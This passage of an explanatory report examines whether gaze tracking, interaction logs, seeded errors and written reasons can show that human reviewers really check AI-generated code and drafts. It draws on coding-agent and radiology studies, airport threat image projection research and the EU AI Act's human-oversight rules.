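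The researchers also estimated how well each measure predicted success after adjusting for the other measures and task order. They reported odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that higher values of a measure go with better odds of fixing the defect. The odds ratio for fixation rate was 1.67, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.87 to 3.22. That interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no relationship. For time on task, the ratio was 5.32, with an interval from 2.50 to 11.35.

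Longer time on task is partly a result of noticing the defect, though. People took 10.8 minutes on average when they noticed it and 5.8 when they missed it, but those who noticed it then had to repair the code and test it again. Participants spent 62 percent of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed it, and repair explains this difference less well. They may have been reading and thinking during these pauses, or waiting for the agent. Ordinary software can record both time and typing without an eye tracker.

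The experiment's reported measures cover how often and how far the eyes moved but not what they landed on, so it is unclear whether measuring gaze at the error would have worked better. The measures also don't show whether the 11 people who missed the wrong "<=" had read that line. Without that information, an analyst could not sort these misses into search, recognition and decision errors as radiology researchers do.

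### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each silent-defect task through the messages participants sent, the code they ran and the edits they made. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks. In 40, they tested a specific requirement of the task. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, recognised the defect in 30 and went on to fix it in 26. Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, such as reading and editing the code directly.

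The 43 failures therefore divide as follows.

| How far the review got | Failed tasks |
|---|---|
| Only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Extra checks, but none aimed at a particular requirement | 23 |
| A check aimed at a requirement, but not one that could expose the defect | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect on the screen, but not recognised | 5 |
| Defect recognised but not fixed | 4 |

The largest group did check the agent's work, but in ways that could not have caught the error. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task, asking the agent to check its own work, or even running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

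A record of how much each person looked at the code would probably not have identified this group, because someone who reruns the supplied example and reads the whole function has looked at everything on the screen. The five people who produced the evidence and misread it resemble the engineering students in Manzey and colleagues' control-room experiment, who opened every reading that contradicted the automated aid and still followed the aid.

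The improvement between the two halves of the session also had little to do with the amount of checking. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28 percent of silent defects before this feedback and 51 percent after it, yet the share of tasks with extra checks stayed at about 92 percent. They had become better at targeting their checks and interpreting the results. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the experiment itself; one participant said that failing a task had suggested there "might be a trap" in the questions.

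A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

### Measuring how people read

To find out whether a reviewer read a particular line, researchers have to match gaze positions to text that scrolls and changes. Software for programmers can now do this automatically. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a code editor add-on converted each gaze position into a file, line and column, and then into the word of code at that point. One sample entry records a 286-millisecond gaze on a function name in line 26.

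An eye tracker's typical error is about as large as the spacing between lines of print, so the software may assign a look to the line above or below the one the reviewer was reading. Larger type helps, as does treating several lines as one region.

Once gaze is linked to text, researchers can calculate several measures that have no close equivalent on an X-ray:

- Skipping is the share of words that the eyes never land on. Careful readers also skip many short, predictable words, though people skip more when their minds wander.
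- Re-reading, also called regression, is a move back to an earlier part of the text.
- Saccade length on a page of text suggests whether someone is reading or skimming. Short jumps usually mean word-by-word reading, and long ones mean that the reader is passing over material.
- Switches are moves between the output and whatever it should match, such as the prompt, the requirements or a source article.

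Re-reading is hard to interpret. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that respond to a user's gaze, includes an analysis of one person reading about superdeterminism, an idea in quantum physics. The person looked at the opening after 10 seconds and returned to it at about 47 seconds, which the analysis describes as re-reading the introduction and key claims. The person later went back to an assumption stated earlier. Both someone checking the argument and someone confused by it might read this way.

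Gaze switches between the instructions and the output are the closest measure of what a reviewer must do to find an omission or a departure from the instructions. But a reviewer who remembers the instructions may not need to look back at them, and one who has forgotten why they matter may look back many times without finding anything.

### More time on code with an AI label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, measured gaze on particular pieces of code while 32 software professionals from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines each. Seven segments, ranging from 2 to 25 lines, carried a label for some participants but not others saying that a fictional AI tool had generated the code. Human programmers had written all of it, so any difference in gaze came from the label.

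Participants spent more time looking at most of the longer or more complex segments when these carried the label. For the 25-line segment, the label added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60 percent. For a six-line segment with nested conditions, it added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. Viewing time for very short segments did not differ meaningfully. Saccades were about the same length with and without the label, typically 85 to 110 pixels.

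Khojah and colleagues treat shorter saccades as the sign of a thorough review, so they conclude that the label made people spend more time but not review more thoroughly. That definition is too narrow. A reviewer who reads a function line by line three times makes saccades of the same length as one who does so once, but takes three times as long, and most people would call the repeated reading more thorough. The constant saccade length shows that participants didn't switch from skimming to close reading, but extra passes through the code could explain the longer time.

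Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the segment and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen of the 32 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code, while others read it first as an explanation and then read the code. Part of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the prompt, and a label without a prompt might have had a smaller effect.

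Reviewers could also look at code in similar ways for different reasons. One test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right, but expected AI code to be poor in quality. The manager looked longer at the labelled segments, mainly to check their quality. A developer who expected AI to make logical errors that tests would miss spent about two minutes checking the logic of one labelled segment. Both gaze records would look like extra scrutiny of AI code, but the test manager was much less likely to be looking for a logical error.

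The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which longer fixation on faulty code was associated with finding more bugs. But, as with nodules, people may look longer at a bug because they have found it.

### Gaze and the number of bugs fixed

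Tang and colleagues did score the results. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and fix 12 bugs in three Java programs containing code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They told half of the participants that an AI had written the code, and 11 of the other 14 said afterwards that they had not realised this.

The informed group fixed 57.7 percent of the bugs and the other group 44.6 percent. The informed group also spent more time looking, with fixations totalling 254 seconds per task compared with 207. The experiment doesn't show that the extra looking led to the extra fixes, because the informed group also tended to search through the code more and ask Copilot for help more often, either of which could have improved its results. With 14 people in each group, the differences in bugs fixed (*p* = 0.04) and in fixation time (*p* = 0.05) are only just at the usual threshold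 for significance.

Participants in both groups often switched between the code and the comments above it, which had served as the prompts for Copilot. Tang and colleagues compared how each person divided their time between the two with the bugs that person fixed. The correlation was 0.10, so the division of gaze accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in success. The direction of the correlation is also unclear. The paper defines its ratio as time on code divided by time on comments, but its conclusion that informed participants concentrated more on the prompts makes sense only if the ratio is the other way round.

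Two bugs in one short function show why looking at the right line is enough to catch some errors but not others. The function created a lion for a zoo program, and Copilot's code gave the lion feathers, which participants found ridiculous as soon as they noticed. The code also gave the lion the wrong default conservation status. That line looks normal, so participants could recognise the error only if they knew the default given in the separate instructions.

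### Claims, sources and AI verdicts

For written claims, a useful gaze record would show whether the reviewer looked at the evidence as well as the AI's conclusion. In *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* (Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), 40 participants judged claims about COVID-19 with the help of a mock AI system. The researchers divided the fact-checking page into separate regions for the claim, the news headlines, the source names, each source's reputation, each article's position and the AI's verdict.

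In one version of the system, participants could adjust the values behind the AI's prediction. This changed how long they looked at the different regions but not how mentally demanding they found the task. *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* reports that people using this version spent the most time evaluating whether claims were correct, and the next most reading the news. Because the design of a page can change where reviewers look, gaze times from two review tools are hard to compare, even if the reviewers are equally careful.

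Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked the gaze of 36 people using imitation Google pages with an AI-written summary above the ordinary search results. Participants engaged significantly more with the summary than with the links below it, but the summary was at the top of the page, which attracts the most attention whatever it contains. The researchers had also removed the summary's links to its sources because they complicated the eye tracking. Participants could still open the ordinary results, but they could not follow a statement in the summary to its source, as a reviewer would need to.

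People can also read a false statement without detecting the error. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-generated text, some of it false. Their brain responses to false words differed from their responses to other words only when they correctly recognised the error. By contrast, DiGirolamo and colleagues suggest that radiologists respond unconsciously to nodules they don't report. If the 2026 result holds for other kinds of text, even a brain recording would do little to reveal the errors that matter most in a review, which are the ones the reader missed.

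### Checks that happen away from the output

All these studies assume that reviewers check an output by looking at it, but people who work with coding agents do much of their checking in other ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits, for example by listing files it must never delete. They then planned the job with it, often dividing the work into small pieces they could test separately. Some watched the agent as it worked, and most reviewed the result afterwards.

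While the agent worked, most participants never actively followed its reasoning, and the rest only glanced at it. They noticed signs such as a task taking unusually long, but they didn't monitor steadily. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that closer monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small, so the pattern may not hold for agents that work on a large job for hours.

Reviewing the finished code was difficult because the developers had not written it, there was a lot of it, and each correction could change other parts that they then had to read again. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers used:

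- They judged the work by the agent's plan, on the assumption that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

The first two shortcuts make gaze on the code a poor measure of the review. One developer said it was easier to read test results than the code. If the tests are good, this developer may catch more errors than someone who reads every line, even though a gaze record would show most of the code unread. Another asked the agent for a diagram of how data moved through a large set of changes, and used it to check that the main parts were in place. An eye tracker that covered only the code would not record this check either.

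An analyst could add the plan, the test results and the diagram to the regions of interest, but gaze on them has the same limits as gaze on code. Every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the automatic checks. The message that all checks had passed was accurate, but a participant who read it carefully could not learn about the defect from it. One participant explained that when the tests and the checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

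Other developers did read everything. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they approved every line because coworkers relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer admitted to being no judge of Go but said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A gaze record might show nearly complete coverage for both, although only the first claimed to understand the code well enough to judge it.

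## Could gaze recording serve as a routine check on reviewers, and what are the alternatives?

Unlike an approval click, a gaze log can show that a reviewer never read the second page of an AI-drafted report. If the tracker was working and the reviewer's gaze never came near that page, the reviewer did not read it on that screen, because nobody can read a paragraph of ordinary print while looking 10 cm to one side of it.

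Gaze recording would also give an employer evidence before an error did any harm. For example, software could block approval of a medication list until the reviewer had looked at every drug. The evidence is weaker for images, where skilled readers clear some areas without looking directly at them, and for code that a programmer checks by running tests.

Software logs can reveal some of these gaps without an eye tracker. If the second page appears only after scrolling, the log shows whether the reviewer ever displayed it. An eye tracker adds information when several items are on screen at once, such as when a reviewer approves a draft report without looking at the scan beside it.

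### Flagging single reviews

Most poor reviews would be less clear-cut, because the reviewer would have looked at every page, but only briefly. To flag these, software would need a threshold for coverage, dwell time or some combination of measures, and it will flag some careful reviews and miss some poor ones.

Suppose a team completes 1,000 reviews, 50 of them cursory, and a detector has 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. It would flag 40 of the 50 cursory reviews and 190 of the 950 careful ones. Only 40 of the 230 flags (17 percent) would be correct, so a manager who challenged every flagged reviewer would usually be wrong.

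An accuracy of 80 percent is also generous, since programs that detect mind wandering during reading have done worse. For half of its flags to be right, the detector could flag no more than 40 careful reviews, which requires a specificity of about 96 percent. If half of all reviews were cursory, 80 percent of the original detector's flags would be right, but a company could discover the problem by rechecking a small sample.

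Repeated flags don't prove that a reviewer is cursory, because some of the detector's mistakes will recur with the same person. It may keep flagging an expert who searches efficiently, or someone whose glasses interfere with the tracker. If the mistakes were random, repeated flags would be enough to tell reviewers apart, since a careful reviewer would collect about 4 flags in 20 reviews and a consistently cursory one about 16.

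The flags are more useful for choosing which reviews a second person should repeat, which doesn't require accusing anyone. In the example, repeating the 230 flagged reviews would cover 40 of the 50 cursory ones, whereas repeating 230 chosen at random would cover about 12.

### Comparing interfaces, training people and auditing a team

Gaze data suit comparisons between interfaces, because averages over many people are less sensitive to mistakes about any one of them. If 40 reviewers tried two layouts for AI-drafted reports, and 36 looked at the source scan with one layout but only 22 with the other, misjudging two or three of them would not change the conclusion. Researchers can run the trial in a laboratory, with a good tracker and volunteers whose jobs don't depend on the results.

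Such a trial should also include known errors, because a layout that makes people look at the scan may not help them notice when the scan contradicts the report. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, propose controlled experiments of this kind to find out which explanations of an AI's output best support oversight. They warn that designing and interpreting these experiments takes specialists, and that results may not carry over from one setting to another.

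Training people to look at more of an image has mostly failed to improve detection. Gaze data may be more useful for explaining a particular mistake. If the trainer knows where the error was, the recording shows whether the trainee never looked at it or looked and accepted it.

The same approach could work for a whole team. Suppose reviewers miss 10 of 50 planted errors and never look at 7 of those 10. This suggests that workload or screen layout is a more likely cause than lack of knowledge. It is weak evidence, though, because with only 10 misses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share never viewed runs from about 40 to 89 percent.

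### Trackers outside the laboratory

Laboratory recordings depend on conditions that few offices could reproduce. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), participants rested their heads 57.2 cm from the screen and looked at nine calibration targets before they began. The researchers checked the tracker's accuracy between trials and recalibrated it when it had drifted. A reviewer at a desk, by contrast, leans back, turns to talk to colleagues and puts on reading glasses.

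An ordinary webcam has no infrared lamp and captures few pixels of each eye, so its error is usually several degrees, compared with about half a degree for a good infrared tracker. On a screen 57 cm away, an error of 4 degrees is about 4 cm, or eight lines of print. This is accurate enough to tell which half of the screen a person was looking at, but not which sentence. To allow for that error, the region of interest around a 5 mm nodule would need a 4 cm margin on each side, making it 8.5 cm across.

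Lost data are another problem. In the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, nearly a quarter of one radiologist's recordings without AI were unusable. If the software treats missing data as not looking, it penalises people whose eyes are hard to track, but if it ignores missing data, a reviewer can avoid the check by sitting outside the camera's range.

A single threshold for everyone would also be unfair, because coverage differs so much even between radiologists searching the same scans. Software could instead compare each reviewer with a baseline of their own usual behaviour. But if someone had always reviewed carelessly, their carelessness would count as normal, and if the software kept updating the baseline, a slow decline would never trigger a flag. To avoid both problems, the employer would have to record the baseline during sessions in which the reviewer demonstrably caught errors.

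### When viewing becomes a target

Once an employer scores gaze, reviewers have a reason to move their eyes just to satisfy the score. They could do this quickly, since 13 seconds of random fixations can cover most of an image.

This risk is so far inferred from incentives. The studies of gaze in radiology and code review did not reward or penalise people for their gaze scores, so they cannot show whether reviewers would cheat. The closest evidence is the "speeding tickets" experiment, in which the tickets slowed people down without making them more accurate. Gaube and colleagues describe productivity targets that push the other way by rewarding reviewers for accepting AI outputs quickly. A reviewer with both a gaze target and a productivity target would do best by sweeping their eyes over the page and approving the output.

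A viewing score could also push honest reviewers towards a poor method. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistakes the AI was likely to make. A rule that reviewers must look at everything would impose the method these participants disliked, although their impressions are weaker evidence than a count of errors caught.

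Monitoring might still help. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected more targets when researchers filmed them searching. But filming did not reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reviewers of a good AI have to find rare errors.

### What gaze records reveal about the reviewer

Besides where a reviewer looked, an eye tracker can record pupil size and eye movements that hint at mental effort or a wandering mind. A record kept for years might show the effects of tiredness, ageing or illness. The log must also include what was on the screen, so it may contain copies of patient records or confidential code.

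Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical and safety purposes. Langer and colleagues note that the Act allows systems to infer physical states such as fatigue, and they ask whether fatigue still counts as physical if it is a symptom of depression. The ban would probably cover software that claimed to detect a reviewer's frustration, but software that only logs which pages a reviewer looked at infers neither emotions nor physical states.

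A company that used AI to judge from gaze whether its reviewers were doing their job might have to appoint someone to oversee that AI, because the system may count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI used in employment among the stand-alone high-risk systems, and the Act's list covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

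Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a gaze recording linked to a named employee is personal data, so the employer needs a legal basis for collecting it, must tell employees about it and may collect no more than the purpose requires. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. National rules can add conditions. In Germany, for instance, works councils have a say over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. An employer who could learn the same thing from a scrolling log would find it hard to argue that recording their gaze was necessary.

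### What rules on human oversight ask for

The main legal duty in the EU comes from Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (text consolidated at 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 requires that overseers have these abilities, but it doesn't require evidence that anyone inspected a particular output.

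The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring such a check in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. These systems must also log who took part in the verification, but they need not log what those people looked at.

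Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, last updated in October 2026, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, partly because the European standards bodies had missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight.

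Standards matter because a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the Act. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant. They describe two ways to test oversight. An auditor could work through a checklist, confirming for example that the overseer has heard about automation bias and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but ineffective oversight may pass. Researchers could instead observe overseers at work and count how many wrong outputs they catch. This measures effectiveness, but it is expensive and may need repeating whenever the AI or the staff change.

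Guidance so far relies mostly on records of decisions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. For oversight, these include an audit trail of the system's actions and decisions, and an ordinary approval log could satisfy that. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends recording what the AI proposed and what the person finally did.

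AESIA's guide also suggests testing directly whether people catch mistakes, using a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The guide restricts this mode to test environments because a planted error in real use could cause harm. But doctors who know they are in a test may check more carefully than they do in routine work.

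### Seeded errors and the airport model

Airports plant test images during real work, using a system called threat image projection. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. Screeners know that the system tests them, but not on which bags.

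The largest evaluation comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, who analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

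*r*ₖ = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, the ideal when a score affects someone's job, required 357 projections per screener, but the average screener saw only 345 in six months.

The test also became less informative over time. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 projections, because most screeners were catching nearly everything and their scores hardly differed. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90 percent.

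The researchers tested whether the scores predict detection of real objects by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners passed 79 percent of these tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 46 percent higher odds of passing, which would raise an average screener's chance from 79 to about 85 percent. The scores therefore distinguish between screeners, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would catch, since screeners detected a larger share of the projections than of the smuggled items.

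Unrealistic images are one likely reason. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners who rated a representative sample of the images found visible artifacts in 24 percent. Buser and colleagues put the share that looked unrealistic for any reason at about a third. An image that looks pasted in is easy to catch, so catching it shows little about how the screener would do with a real bomb.

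An organisation could adapt this method for AI outputs by planting known errors among the drafts its reviewers check. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 percent. At one planted error in every 50 drafts, a sample of 50 errors requires 2,500 reviews. A team might complete them in a month, but one person could need most of a year, so the method suits teams better than individuals.

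The kind of error matters as much as the number. Becker and colleagues asked people to search for a T or an O among similar letters, and added extra trials with known targets and feedback. When all the extra targets were Ts, people got better at finding Ts but not Os, and when they were all Os, the reverse happened. In a version with eye tracking, the extra trials raised detection from 68 to 76 percent. People still inspected the same number of letters before deciding that there was no target (about 17 of 24), but they had changed which letters they looked at first, so a coverage score would not have shown the improvement.

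By analogy, a company that plants misspelled names may train its reviewers to find misspelled names. Missing allergies and misapplied rules are harder to plant convincingly. Mistakes the AI has actually made are realistic, but a company can reuse only the ones someone has already discovered.

A reviewer who rejects every draft will catch every planted error, so the organisation must also count how many correct drafts each reviewer rejects. The organisation must then intercept any planted error that a reviewer approves. Airports can do this because the screening system identifies which threats are projections. A hospital would need an equally dependable way to keep a false dose out of a patient's record.

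### Checks that need neither a camera nor planted errors

| Check | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze log | An item was on the screen but the reviewer never looked at it | Looking is not the same as understanding |
| Seeded errors | What share of known errors reviewers catch | Real errors may be different or harder |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | What the reviewer concluded alone, and whether they then changed it | Extra time; impractical for long drafts |
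| Time and interaction log | The reviewer never opened an item, or approved it within seconds | Waiting and scrolling can pass for checking |
| Written reasons | Which evidence the reviewer claims to have used | A reviewer can write them without checking |

When reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, the log shows what each would have done alone. The ten British breast screening readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI missed when they used it than when they read alone, but they did the two readings six weeks apart. If software had stored a first judgement at the same sitting, it would have shown each case in which a reader withdrew a correct finding after seeing the AI's result.

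Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer takes extra time, and they may do it carelessly because they know the answer is coming. It is also impractical for something like a 2,000-line program, which reviewers would have to write themselves first. As a partial substitute, they can write down what the output must contain and which tests it must pass before opening it.

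A second reviewer offers another independent judgement, but the benefit is uncertain. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having two people search reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and another in which it did not.

Time and interaction logs are the cheapest option, because most software can already produce them. In the experiment with a coding agent, time on task was a better predictor than eye movements of whether people fixed a hidden defect. Designers can make these logs more informative by hiding each piece of evidence until the reviewer clicks on it. The control-room simulation did this, but many of the students opened everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Minimum times are less promising, since Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

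Gaube and colleagues propose a template for documenting oversight that includes written reasons, so that auditors can later see why someone intervened or chose not to. A reason such as "the draft says the left lung is clear, but slice 40 shows a nodule" is good evidence of examination because an auditor can check it. But most outputs of a good system are correct, and a reviewer who agrees with one has little to write beyond "consistent with the scan". Anyone could write that without opening the scan, and an AI assistant could produce a more detailed version in seconds. Auditors could ask reviewers to cite a specific detail from the source even when they agree, which would at least show that a person or some software had found it.
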